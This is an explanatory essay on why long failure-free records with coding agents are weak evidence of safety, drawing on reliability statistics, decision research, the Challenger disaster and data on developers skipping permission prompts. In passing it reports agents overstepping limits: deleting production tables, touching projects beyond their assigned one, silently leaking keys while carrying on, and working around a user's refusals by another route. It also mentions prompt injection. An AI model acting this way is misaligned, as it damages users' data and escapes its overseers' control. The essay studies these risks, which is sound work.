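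A change of surroundings can reduce the value of a record even if the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a driverless car that had been through 1,000 traffic scenarios in winter without failing and was about to start driving in summer. Although the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, the 1,000 winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. The exact ratio depends on their assumptions, so it doesn't carry over to coding agents. But a developer who moves an agent from a hobby project to a company's servers should expect a discount of some kind, probably a large one. (A change can also make things safer. Someone who has just taken away the agent's database login has a lower risk than their old record suggests.)

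Some harm goes unnoticed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports that made clear when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases in that last group, which were typically silent leaks of passwords or keys. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Harm that nobody noticed can't appear in a published report, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher.

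If a developer notices only a fraction q of severe failures, a clean record limits q × p instead of p, and the upper limit on p rises from 3/n to 3/(qn). With n = 1,000, a developer who would notice half of them can rule out only rates above 0.6%. More testing doesn't remove doubt about whether failures would be noticed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. The bigger worry then was whether the tests would reliably recognize a failure.

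Finally, many of the 1,000 sessions may never have exposed the agent to the hazard. When safety engineers discussed Kalra and Paddock's figures on a mailing list, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the figures hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. A million miles on empty desert roads would be little evidence of how safely a car drives in city traffic.

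Even careful researchers can count the wrong cases. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test of whether a checking system for AI agents would accept defective work. The system accepted none of the defective examples, and an early draft put the upper limit on its error rate at 1.4%, based on all 271 examples in the test. An outside reviewer noticed that only 209 of them were defective. The system could not have wrongly accepted the other 62, so the correct limit was 1.8%.

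For a developer, the correction can be much larger. If the agent could reach the live database in only 50 of the 1,000 sessions, the clean record limits the failure rate in those sessions to about 6%, not 0.3%. At one such session a week, a 6% rate would mean about three severe failures a year. The true rate is almost certainly much lower, but the developer's record can't show that.

A clean record doesn't prove much even when the agents had enough access to cause serious harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval prompts and whose agents had access to production databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. Both were scratch tables that the developer had just made and intended to rebuild, so the deletions were authorized and no production data was lost. All of these sessions would count as clean.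 But the setup didn't distinguish scratch tables from customer tables, and the same access could have led to a severe failure on a different task.

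## How people weigh rare events they learn about from experience

A developer with 1,000 sessions without a failure could calculate what that implies about the failure rate, but few people do that kind of arithmetic about their own lives. In experiments, mostly ones that asked people to choose between gambles for small sums, psychologists have found that people treat the same odds differently depending on how they learned them.

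In a decision from description, people are told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, for example by a drug leaflet that lists side effects. In a decision from experience, they have only the outcomes they have seen. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) give the example of a parent and a doctor who disagree about a vaccine. The parent has read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The doctor knows this figure too, but has also seen many children vaccinated and probably no seizures. A developer deciding whether to read a permission prompt is in the doctor's position, except that the developer usually has no such figure.

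### One gamble, described or sampled

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices for points worth two cents each. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points.

Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabeled buttons, and each press showed them an outcome drawn at random from one of the two options. They could draw for free as many times as they liked before choosing one option for real money. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

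Each of these percentages comes from only 25 people, but in all six such problems the rare outcome seemed to have less influence on the students who sampled. The groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

This was surprising because prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, holds that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. That helps explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. But the evidence for the theory came from gambles with stated odds. The students who sampled acted as if small probabilities were smaller than they are. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

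The gap has held up, although it is smaller than it first appeared. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, and much smaller when both options were risky. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer.

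The choice between reading a command and approving it at a glance looks most like a choice between a safe option and a risky one, because reading always takes a little time and skimming nearly always does no harm. If the laboratory results apply to developers at all, the 20-point figure is more relevant.

### Missing the loss or ignoring it

Many of the students who took the gamble had rarely or never seen the loss while sampling. Students typically drew about 15 outcomes, roughly seven from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Of the 25 students who sampled this gamble, 12 saw the loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. In the studies that Wulff and colleagues pooled, people who could stop sampling whenever they liked missed at least one possible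 outcome in 36% of cases.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that these unlucky or incomplete samples explain almost the whole gap. Their example is a choice between two buttons, one with a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and the other with a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people press each button eight times, about 73 will see only zeros from the first and at least one win from the second. These people will naturally choose the second button. They had no way of knowing that the rare win existed, though an experimenter who knows the true odds might say they underweighted it.

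When Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen, prospect theory predicted most choices correctly. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The students' estimates closely matched the frequencies they had seen, and prospect theory applied to those estimates predicted 63% of choices.

This dispute matters for correcting developers' beliefs. If Fox and Hadar are right, a developer who has never seen a severe failure may be weighing the evidence well but have too little of it. Publishing a reliable failure rate would then solve much of the problem. If people underweight rare events even when they know the odds, a published rate would help less.

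Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested this by removing the luck from sampling. They asked students in Boston to choose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. Some read the odds. Others drew all 100 balls from each of two virtual boxes, one at a time, with pencil and paper to keep a tally, so they saw every outcome in exact proportion to its odds. Of those who drew the balls, 38% chose the unlikely large prize, compared with 56% of those who read the odds. The experiment shows people giving too little weight to a rare win, but they may not treat a rare disaster the same way.

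Wulff and colleagues picked out the cases where people happened to have seen outcomes in about the right proportions. A gap remained in five of the six gambles for which they had enough data. Incomplete samples were the largest cause of the gap, but not the only one.

People may also neglect rare events because they give extra weight to recent outcomes, and a rare event has usually not happened lately. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people chose when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop once a run of similar outcomes has made up their minds, which would make the last draws look influential. This finding is hard to apply to developers because every session has real consequences for them, so they don't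 sample first and choose afterwards.

Researchers have also tried to measure directly how heavily people weight the frequencies they have experienced. The results are mixed. In the review by Wulff and colleagues, 12 analyses found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and the rest fell in between or were inconclusive. The safest reading is that people often act as if they underweight rare events, mainly because they haven't seen enough of them, and that nobody has fully explained the rest of the effect.

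### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

Developers also read warnings, often after months of uneventful use. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied how experience and warnings combine, using a loss much rarer than those in the earlier experiments. People chose 100 times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a one in 1,000 chance of costing $15.

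Everyone received the same warning about the $15 loss and its odds. Half saw it before they started. The other half saw it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true all along. The order should make no difference to someone who reasons by Bayes' theorem, because by the halfway point both groups have the same warning and similar safe experience.

The timing of the warning made a considerable difference. In the second version of the experiment, everyone saw what both buttons paid on every round, so the two groups had the same information. In the last 50 rounds, people warned early chose the risky button 53% of the time, and people warned late chose it 80% of the time. In a third version, which hid any loss until the end, the figures were 46% and 71%.

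Part of the reason was habit, since people tended to repeat their earlier choices. But Barron and colleagues estimated that habits formed before the halfway point explained only 10% to 30% of the difference. The rest seemed to come from the early warning influencing how people approached the task more than the later one did. In a fourth version, people watched the first 50 rounds instead of choosing. The timing of the warning then made no clear difference, and even those warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning apparently works best when people have to act on it at once. If that carries over to coding agents, a warning on the screen where a developer sets permissions should work better than the same warning in an introductory guide.

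People may have had good reason to keep pressing the risky button. Pressing it 100 times earned $1.49 more on average than pressing the safe one, with a 9.5% chance of at least one $15 loss. Still, when the researchers fully described both buttons to another group and asked which they would like to play 100 times, only 28% chose the risky one. Repeatedly collecting the extra three cents seems to have made the risk more attractive than reading about it did.

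The late warning did have some effect. In the first version of the experiment, people in that group chose the risky button 84% of the time before the warning and about 63% afterwards. Wu and colleagues, however, found that developers who knew of incidents reviewed their agents' actions less closely. Safe experience could explain why a warning makes little difference to a developer, but these experiments give no reason to think that a warning makes people more careless than they were before.

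Barron and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In 1995, the stomach drug cisapride received the US Food and Drug Administration's strongest type of warning. Its use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users may have had a good reason to continue, because someone who has taken a drug without trouble has learned something about how their own body handles it.

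The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes this "familiarity effect" as one of the most consistent findings in research on product warnings. However, how familiar people feel is only loosely related to how much they have used the product, so a developer might feel familiar with a new agent after a week because it resembles the previous one.

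People also give up precautions that they have paid for. Yechiam, Erev and Barron reported in 2006 that most buyers of new cars in Israel in the late 1990s chose more expensive radios with detachable panels, which protect against theft. After two weeks, most had stopped detaching the panel. They had evidently thought protection against theft was worth some money, but detaching the panel was a daily bother and thefts almost never happened. For the same reason, developers could easily abandon a rule that makes an agent ask before every database command.

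### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people who act as if a rare event won't happen often do not think it very unlikely. They had 24 students choose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost 3 points on average. After each of the last 50 choices, students estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next.

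On average, the students estimated the chance of a loss at 27%, well above the true figure. If that were right, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, nearly twice as much as the safe option. Yet they took the gamble 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of a loss and mostly chose as if it were unlikely.

Barron and Yechiam suggest that estimates and choices depend on different mental processes. Rare events stand out in memory, which makes them seem more frequent when people estimate how often they happen. Random errors also tend to push estimates of small probabilities upwards, because there is more room above them than below. Choices seem to depend more on a few remembered outcomes, which usually don't include the rare one.

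Estimates and choices even moved in opposite directions after a loss. Students thought another loss less likely on the next round, but they were also less willing to gamble. The researchers found the same contrast in a survey about suicide bombings in Israel. Students said they were more cautious on the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day. Other students, asked about the danger itself, rated another attack as less likely after a fatal one. (In fact, attacks were almost twice as common on the day after an attack, though the difference could have been due to chance.)

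Beliefs still mattered in a second experiment with 40 students, where those who gave higher estimates of a bad outcome took the gamble less often. The students in Fox and Hadar's experiment gave quite accurate estimates, so not every study finds overestimation. Asking for an estimate gives some information about how someone will behave, but doesn't reliably predict it.

This may help explain why so many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were worried about unsafe commands and still skimmed some prompts. It also complicates efforts to correct developers' beliefs. A developer who wants to say "very unlikely" might answer 1%, a hundred times too high if the true rate is one in 10,000. Telling this developer the true rate would make the belief more accurate, but it might also remove one of their few reasons to be careful.

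### From small gambles to live systems

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying their results to developers is an inference. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) describes the usual laboratory task, in which people repeatedly choose between two options on the basis of numbers, as a simplification. Developers' experience differs from this task in several ways that could matter.

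The most obvious difference between these experiments and developers' work is the stakes. Someone who doesn't mind losing 64 cents may be much more careful with a customer database. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, but the payments in such experiments are small. Developers can also inspect a risk before taking it. In the experiments, the risky button looks the same every time, but a command to delete a table looks different from a command to run the tests, so a developer who skims a hundred harmless prompts might still stop at the dangerous one.

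Other differences probably make things worse. Most of the laboratory events called "rare" had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, so people could expect to see them sooner or later. Most developers will go a year without seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions. The finding about incomplete samples transfers best to developers, because it follows from arithmetic and applies at any stakes. Late warnings plausibly have less effect on developers too, given the similar pattern with cisapride. The claim that people underweight odds they know well is the least certain, because the evidence comes from small gambles and researchers still disagree about it.

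An experiment with developers could settle some of these questions. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) asked people to operate a simulated system for 20 periods of ten trials each. Participants could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100 points. Researchers could adapt this design to coding agents by having developers work on a disposable project for several days, with a few destructive commands planted among the routine ones. They could warn half the developers at the start and the other half midway, then compare which prompts each group read.

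### When people use a stated base rate

Even a developer who has been told the base rate may not use it. Kahneman and Tversky found in the 1970s that people often neglect base rates when they also have information about the particular case. In one experiment, they told some people that a personality sketch came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. People gave almost the same probability that the sketch described an engineer in both cases, because they judged by how much the person sounded like one. Similarly, if an agent writes tidy code and explains itself well, a developer could judge it unlikely to delete a database, even if they know how often agents do.

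Another of their problems shows the size of the error. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In this city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colors correctly 80% of the time. Most people think there is about an 80% chance that the cab was blue. The right answer is 41%:

- Of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them blue.
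- The other 85 are green, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of them blue.
- So of the 29 cabs that the witness would call blue, only 12 are.

Critics of this research point out that people do much better when the problem gives counts of cases, like those above, instead of percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that these counts, called natural frequencies, led to far more correct answers, although many people still got the problems wrong. Kahneman and Tversky themselves found that people gave more weight to a base rate that suggested a cause. When they changed the cab problem so that the two companies were the same size but green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents, people's answers moved towards the correct one. A high accident rate suggests that a company's drivers are reckless, whereas the size of its fleet isn't evidence of how they drive.

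People also seem to handle base rates better when they have learned them firsthand. Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which doctors properly used base rates from their own practice but not those given to them as numbers. In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig describe a related puzzle, which is that babies appear surprisingly good at statistical inference while adults do badly in many experiments. Babies have to learn from examples, whereas the adults often had to work from written figures.

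Few developers can learn the rate of severe agent failures firsthand, so most have to rely on a stated rate. Its wording can make it more useful. "The risk of severe failure is 0.01%" is easy to ignore. For the invented company, it would be more useful to give counts that also point to a cause: nine severe failures in 10,000 sessions with live database access, and one in 90,000 sessions without it.

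## How skipped checks become routine

The experiments with gambles tested people one at a time, without rules about which button to press. Developers mostly work in teams, and many teams have rules, such as reading every command before approving it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization with many rules can gradually stop following them without noticing. In this process, which she called normalization of deviance, a group departs from its own safety rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal practice. Her main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

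### The Challenger O-rings

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The rings were supposed to stay intact. After some flights, though, engineers found that gas had eaten into a ring or leaked past it. Simplified, Vaughan's account of what NASA did about this is a loop:

1. Engineers find an anomaly, such as erosion that the design doesn't allow for.
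2. They study it and arrive at an explanation that makes the damage seem limited and predictable.
3. Officials accept the damage as a tolerable risk, and the shuttle flies again.
4. The flight succeeds, so that amount of damage becomes the new standard, and only something worse counts as an anomaly.

NASA's standard slipped because the agency compared the latest damage each time with what it had accepted before, instead of with the original design. Between 1977 and 1986 the standard went from conservative to very risky, although nobody ever decided to lower it that far. Vaughan didn't think the people involved were reckless. They held their reviews and believed they were being careful.

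The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of a bad explanation. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

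He found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. The usual rule was to run two sample engines without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify, and US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The usual rule would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Some officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed.

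By the time of the accident, people inside the program put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about one in 100, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk of failure at one in 10,000 and NASA's engineers at one in 300, while NASA's managers estimated it at one in 100,000. Feynman's evidence on rockets in general supported the higher estimates, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. The shuttle program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

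The 24 flights without a loss before *Challenger* were weak evidence for the managers' estimate of one failure in 100,000 flights. If the true rate was one in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was still 79%. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates should have favored the managers' estimate by only 56% to 44% after those flights. The burned seals were much better evidence than the flights' outcomes, because a system that fails once in 100,000 flights shouldn't keep coming back with that kind of damage.

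### Near misses that feel like successes

The eroded O-rings were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and both very differently from the one who failed.

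In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option because the situation felt safer to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Barron and Yechiam's students similarly overestimated the chance of a loss and gambled anyway. Developers could therefore report the same probability of a severe failure in a survey every month, and the survey would not show that they had stopped worrying about it.

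Feeling somewhat safer after a near miss can be reasonable. A developer who has no idea what a command might do, and sees it do no harm, has a little evidence that it's safe. But a developer who already has good failure data should barely change their estimate of the risk after one near miss, and should raise it if the near miss reveals a hazard they didn't know about.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) covers decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people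 with different levels of expertise.

Visible damage seems to push people towards the second reading. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told people about a hurricane threat. Those who also heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing about the past. A near miss with memorable bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

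In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, two developers had agents that deleted scratch tables from a production database, as intended. The developers could accurately have said that the agent cleaned up after itself, or that it was able to drop any table they had and picked the right ones that day. Only the second description gives anyone a reason to change the database permissions.

An organization's priorities, including the kind of schedules software teams work to, can make near misses harder to recognize. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after insulating foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, the accident investigators blamed NASA's failure to see the foam as a near miss on a safety climate in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety.

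### How far the comparison with agents goes

Programmers borrowed Vaughan's idea well before they had coding agents. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* collects practices that seemed ordinary to people inside a software company but horrified outsiders. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI. He argued that companies had started to treat language model output as reliable and to mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

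Rehberger was concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that he worried about whether anyone would care about these attacks before one caused real economic harm and made headlines, and that Rehberger's essay addressed this worry. Willison summarized the danger as organizations getting away with ignoring their safety rules until the habit becomes part of their culture.

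The argument is strongest for attacks. A year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried yet, and attempts can jump once attackers see a way to profit. Accidental deletions don't depend on anyone's intentions, so a long record without them is better evidence, within the limits set by the rule of three.

*Challenger* is a weaker comparison for an individual developer who approves prompts without reading them. NASA had a written standard and could see from the burned O-rings that something was wrong, while many developers have no written rule and see nothing unusual in a two-hundredth harmless test run. Psychologists would call the developer's behavior habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal.

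A closer parallel is an agent that does something odd without bad consequences. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee found this "pretty bizarre" and couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. A team could easily explain such behavior as initiative, leave the permissions unchanged, and be less surprised next time. That would be Vaughan's loop, though the interviews don't show any team completing it.

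### What changes with experience

Usage data from Claude Code show people giving up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions on full auto-approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after one message from the user.)

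The first figure probably reflects, in part, developers learning to trust the agent. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so everyone who preferred auto-approval had to find the setting first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some of the rise may come from users configuring the product the way they wanted it.

The two ends of the curve may also represent different kinds of users. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results the following February. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have favored auto-approval from the start, and anyone who quit after a bad experience is missing from the later part of the curve. Separating growing trust from survivorship bias would require comparing the same people's early and late sessions.

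Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines. One said they had three hours to deliver something, and tested and shipped the code without reading any of it. Another interviewee, though, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

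Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval shouldn't count as a preference, because it may come from fatigue or hurry. It shouldn't count as a belief either, since a developer who has clicked "allow" 500 times may think that agents are safe or may just want to finish work for the day.

By mid-2026, a lot of Claude Code use involved little or no manual approval. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June, about half of terminal users had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users approved 97% of the prompts that still appeared.

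The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. Anthropic contrasts the figure with users' response to plans, the outlines of proposed work that Claude Code sometimes presents for approval. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they clearly can push back when something gets their attention. But a plan can be wrong in many harmless ways, such as using a library the developer dislikes, so users would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

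### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by having a research vendor show 1,053 paid professional testers one that they should refuse. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

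143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic presents the decline as people getting worse over time, and fatigue is a natural explanation, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The early figure deserves more attention than the decline. Five out of six people missed the command even when they were fresh, so even without fatigue, a company's reviewers would still let most such commands through.

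The experiment shows that the testers were inattentive, but not that they believed agents were safe, since nobody asked them. Someone who doesn't read a command will approve it even if they think one command in ten is dangerous, while someone who reads a plainly destructive command should refuse it even if they think agents almost never do anything dangerous. Beliefs could matter indirectly, by making people decide that the prompts aren't worth reading. But the testers had another reason not to read them, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose.

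Some people may also have read the command without understanding it. This is less likely with a command chosen to be obviously dangerous than with the prompts developers see at work. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 public reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 reports the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and even a careful reading of the prompt wouldn't reveal what it does.

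Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. In a more recent experiment, people who watched short dashcam videos missed more than twice the share of hazards when 4% of the videos contained one as when 50% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a find.

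The 1,053 testers had one dangerous command to find, sometimes among more than 50 ordinary ones, and didn't know to look for it. Participants in the visual experiments knew they were looking for a target, so the testers' much higher miss rate isn't surprising. As models improve and dangerous commands from coding agents become rarer, reviewers will probably get worse at spotting the ones that remain.

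People are much better at blocking an agent's unwanted actions when those actions are more frequent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Most of them allowed a fairly harmless one, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding it, they blocked 68%. The prompts also described each action in plain language, which probably helped, so rarity doesn't explain all of the difference between 68% and 13.6%.

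Approving prompts without reading them can also be reasonable, depending on what the agent can access. At the invented company from earlier, each developer's agent makes 100,000 tool calls a year, and one call in a million causes a severe failure costing $200,000. If every call produced a prompt and the developer spent five seconds reading each one, that would take 139 hours a year, or $13,900 worth of time at $100 an hour. Catching every failure would prevent an expected loss of $20,000, so reading would narrowly pay for itself. Catching 13.6%, as the testers did, would prevent only about $2,700. For a developer whose agent always has live database access, the expected loss is $180,000 a year, and reading would save about $24,500 even at the testers' catch rate. These two kinds of developer might look the same in an approval log.

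### Different supervision or less of it?

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often, which some people take as a sign that these users have moved to a better kind of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on Anthropic's data to suggest that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". The same document cites both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity as identifying approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, so its view of manual approval is not especially favorable.

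This reply has some merit. Reading approval prompts is only one way to supervise an agent, and may be one of the worst. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69.2% interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. An experienced developer who puts the agent in a sandbox and reviews its finished code may be safer than a beginner who clicks through 200 prompts, but will look more careless in the approval data.

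But the interruption figures don't establish that this is what experienced users are doing. The Decoder, summarizing the same data, said that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Going from 5% to 9% of turns is a large relative increase, but it still leaves 91% without an interruption. Fully auto-approved turns don't stop for permission, so each may contain more actions that a user could object to. People also interrupt for many reasons, such as thinking of a better approach or noticing the agent editing the wrong file. To settle the question, the data would need to record why users interrupted and whether the agent was about to do something harmful.

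Some of the other substitutes are also weaker than they sound. In the same survey, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they sometimes stopped reading the agent's displayed reasoning early or skipped it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

So the reply works best for ordinary errors, which leave time to step in. For a severe failure, the supervision that matters happens before the session starts, when someone decides what the agent can access. Approvals and interruptions don't measure this earlier supervision, and nobody has yet shown that experienced users do more of it.

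### When the vendor changes the rule

Anthropic used the approval figures and the tester experiment to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

This superficially resembles the last step in Vaughan's loop, because people had stopped taking a check seriously and the official standard then changed to match what they were doing. But Anthropic had test results, whereas NASA's managers relied on the fact that nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, found that human reviewers missed most of them, and reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Tests showing that a check fails are a good reason to replace it, and NASA should have treated its O-rings the same way.

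Anthropic has an interest in the result. Its announcement says that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), which gives the company a good reason to want fewer prompts regardless of the safety data. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for developers guarding their own production systems, because the testers had no customers to lose. An outside group could find out whether it is slightly or far too low by repeating the experiment with volunteers on their real projects, since changing only the text of a prompt puts nothing at risk.

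The new default also affects what developers can learn from using an agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. Prompts are a poor safeguard when nobody reads them, but they occasionally let a developer see that the agent is trying to delete something it shouldn't. Without them, a developer might go a year without seeing a single attempt. Developers could still learn about some of these attempts if they looked at blocked actions. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks presumably stopped harmless commands, and others may have prevented real damage. A developer who never checks which is which will remember them all as minor interruptions.

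## Whose experience gets told

A developer who has never had a severe failure, and now sees few prompts, learns about such failures mostly from other people. Those people are not a random sample of agent users. An account of an agent's work reaches the developer only if someone adopts agents, keeps using them, notices what the agent did, is free to talk about it, and bothers to do so. At each stage, people with bad experiences may drop out at a different rate from people with good ones, and judging only by those who remain is an error called survivorship bias.

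### Who starts and who stops

Adoption is the first filter on whose experience gets told, and it is hard to guess which way it biases the accounts. A bank that bans agents contributes none. If it had used them, their failures might have been unusually damaging, or unusually good backups might have limited the damage.

Some of those who do start quit because of a bad outcome. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, calls the resulting gap in the evidence the undersampling of failure. In an interview with Krakovsky (2004), he recalled a seminar speaker who praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting and for winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly. Firms that do badly close or change course, so risk-taking looks profitable among those that remain.

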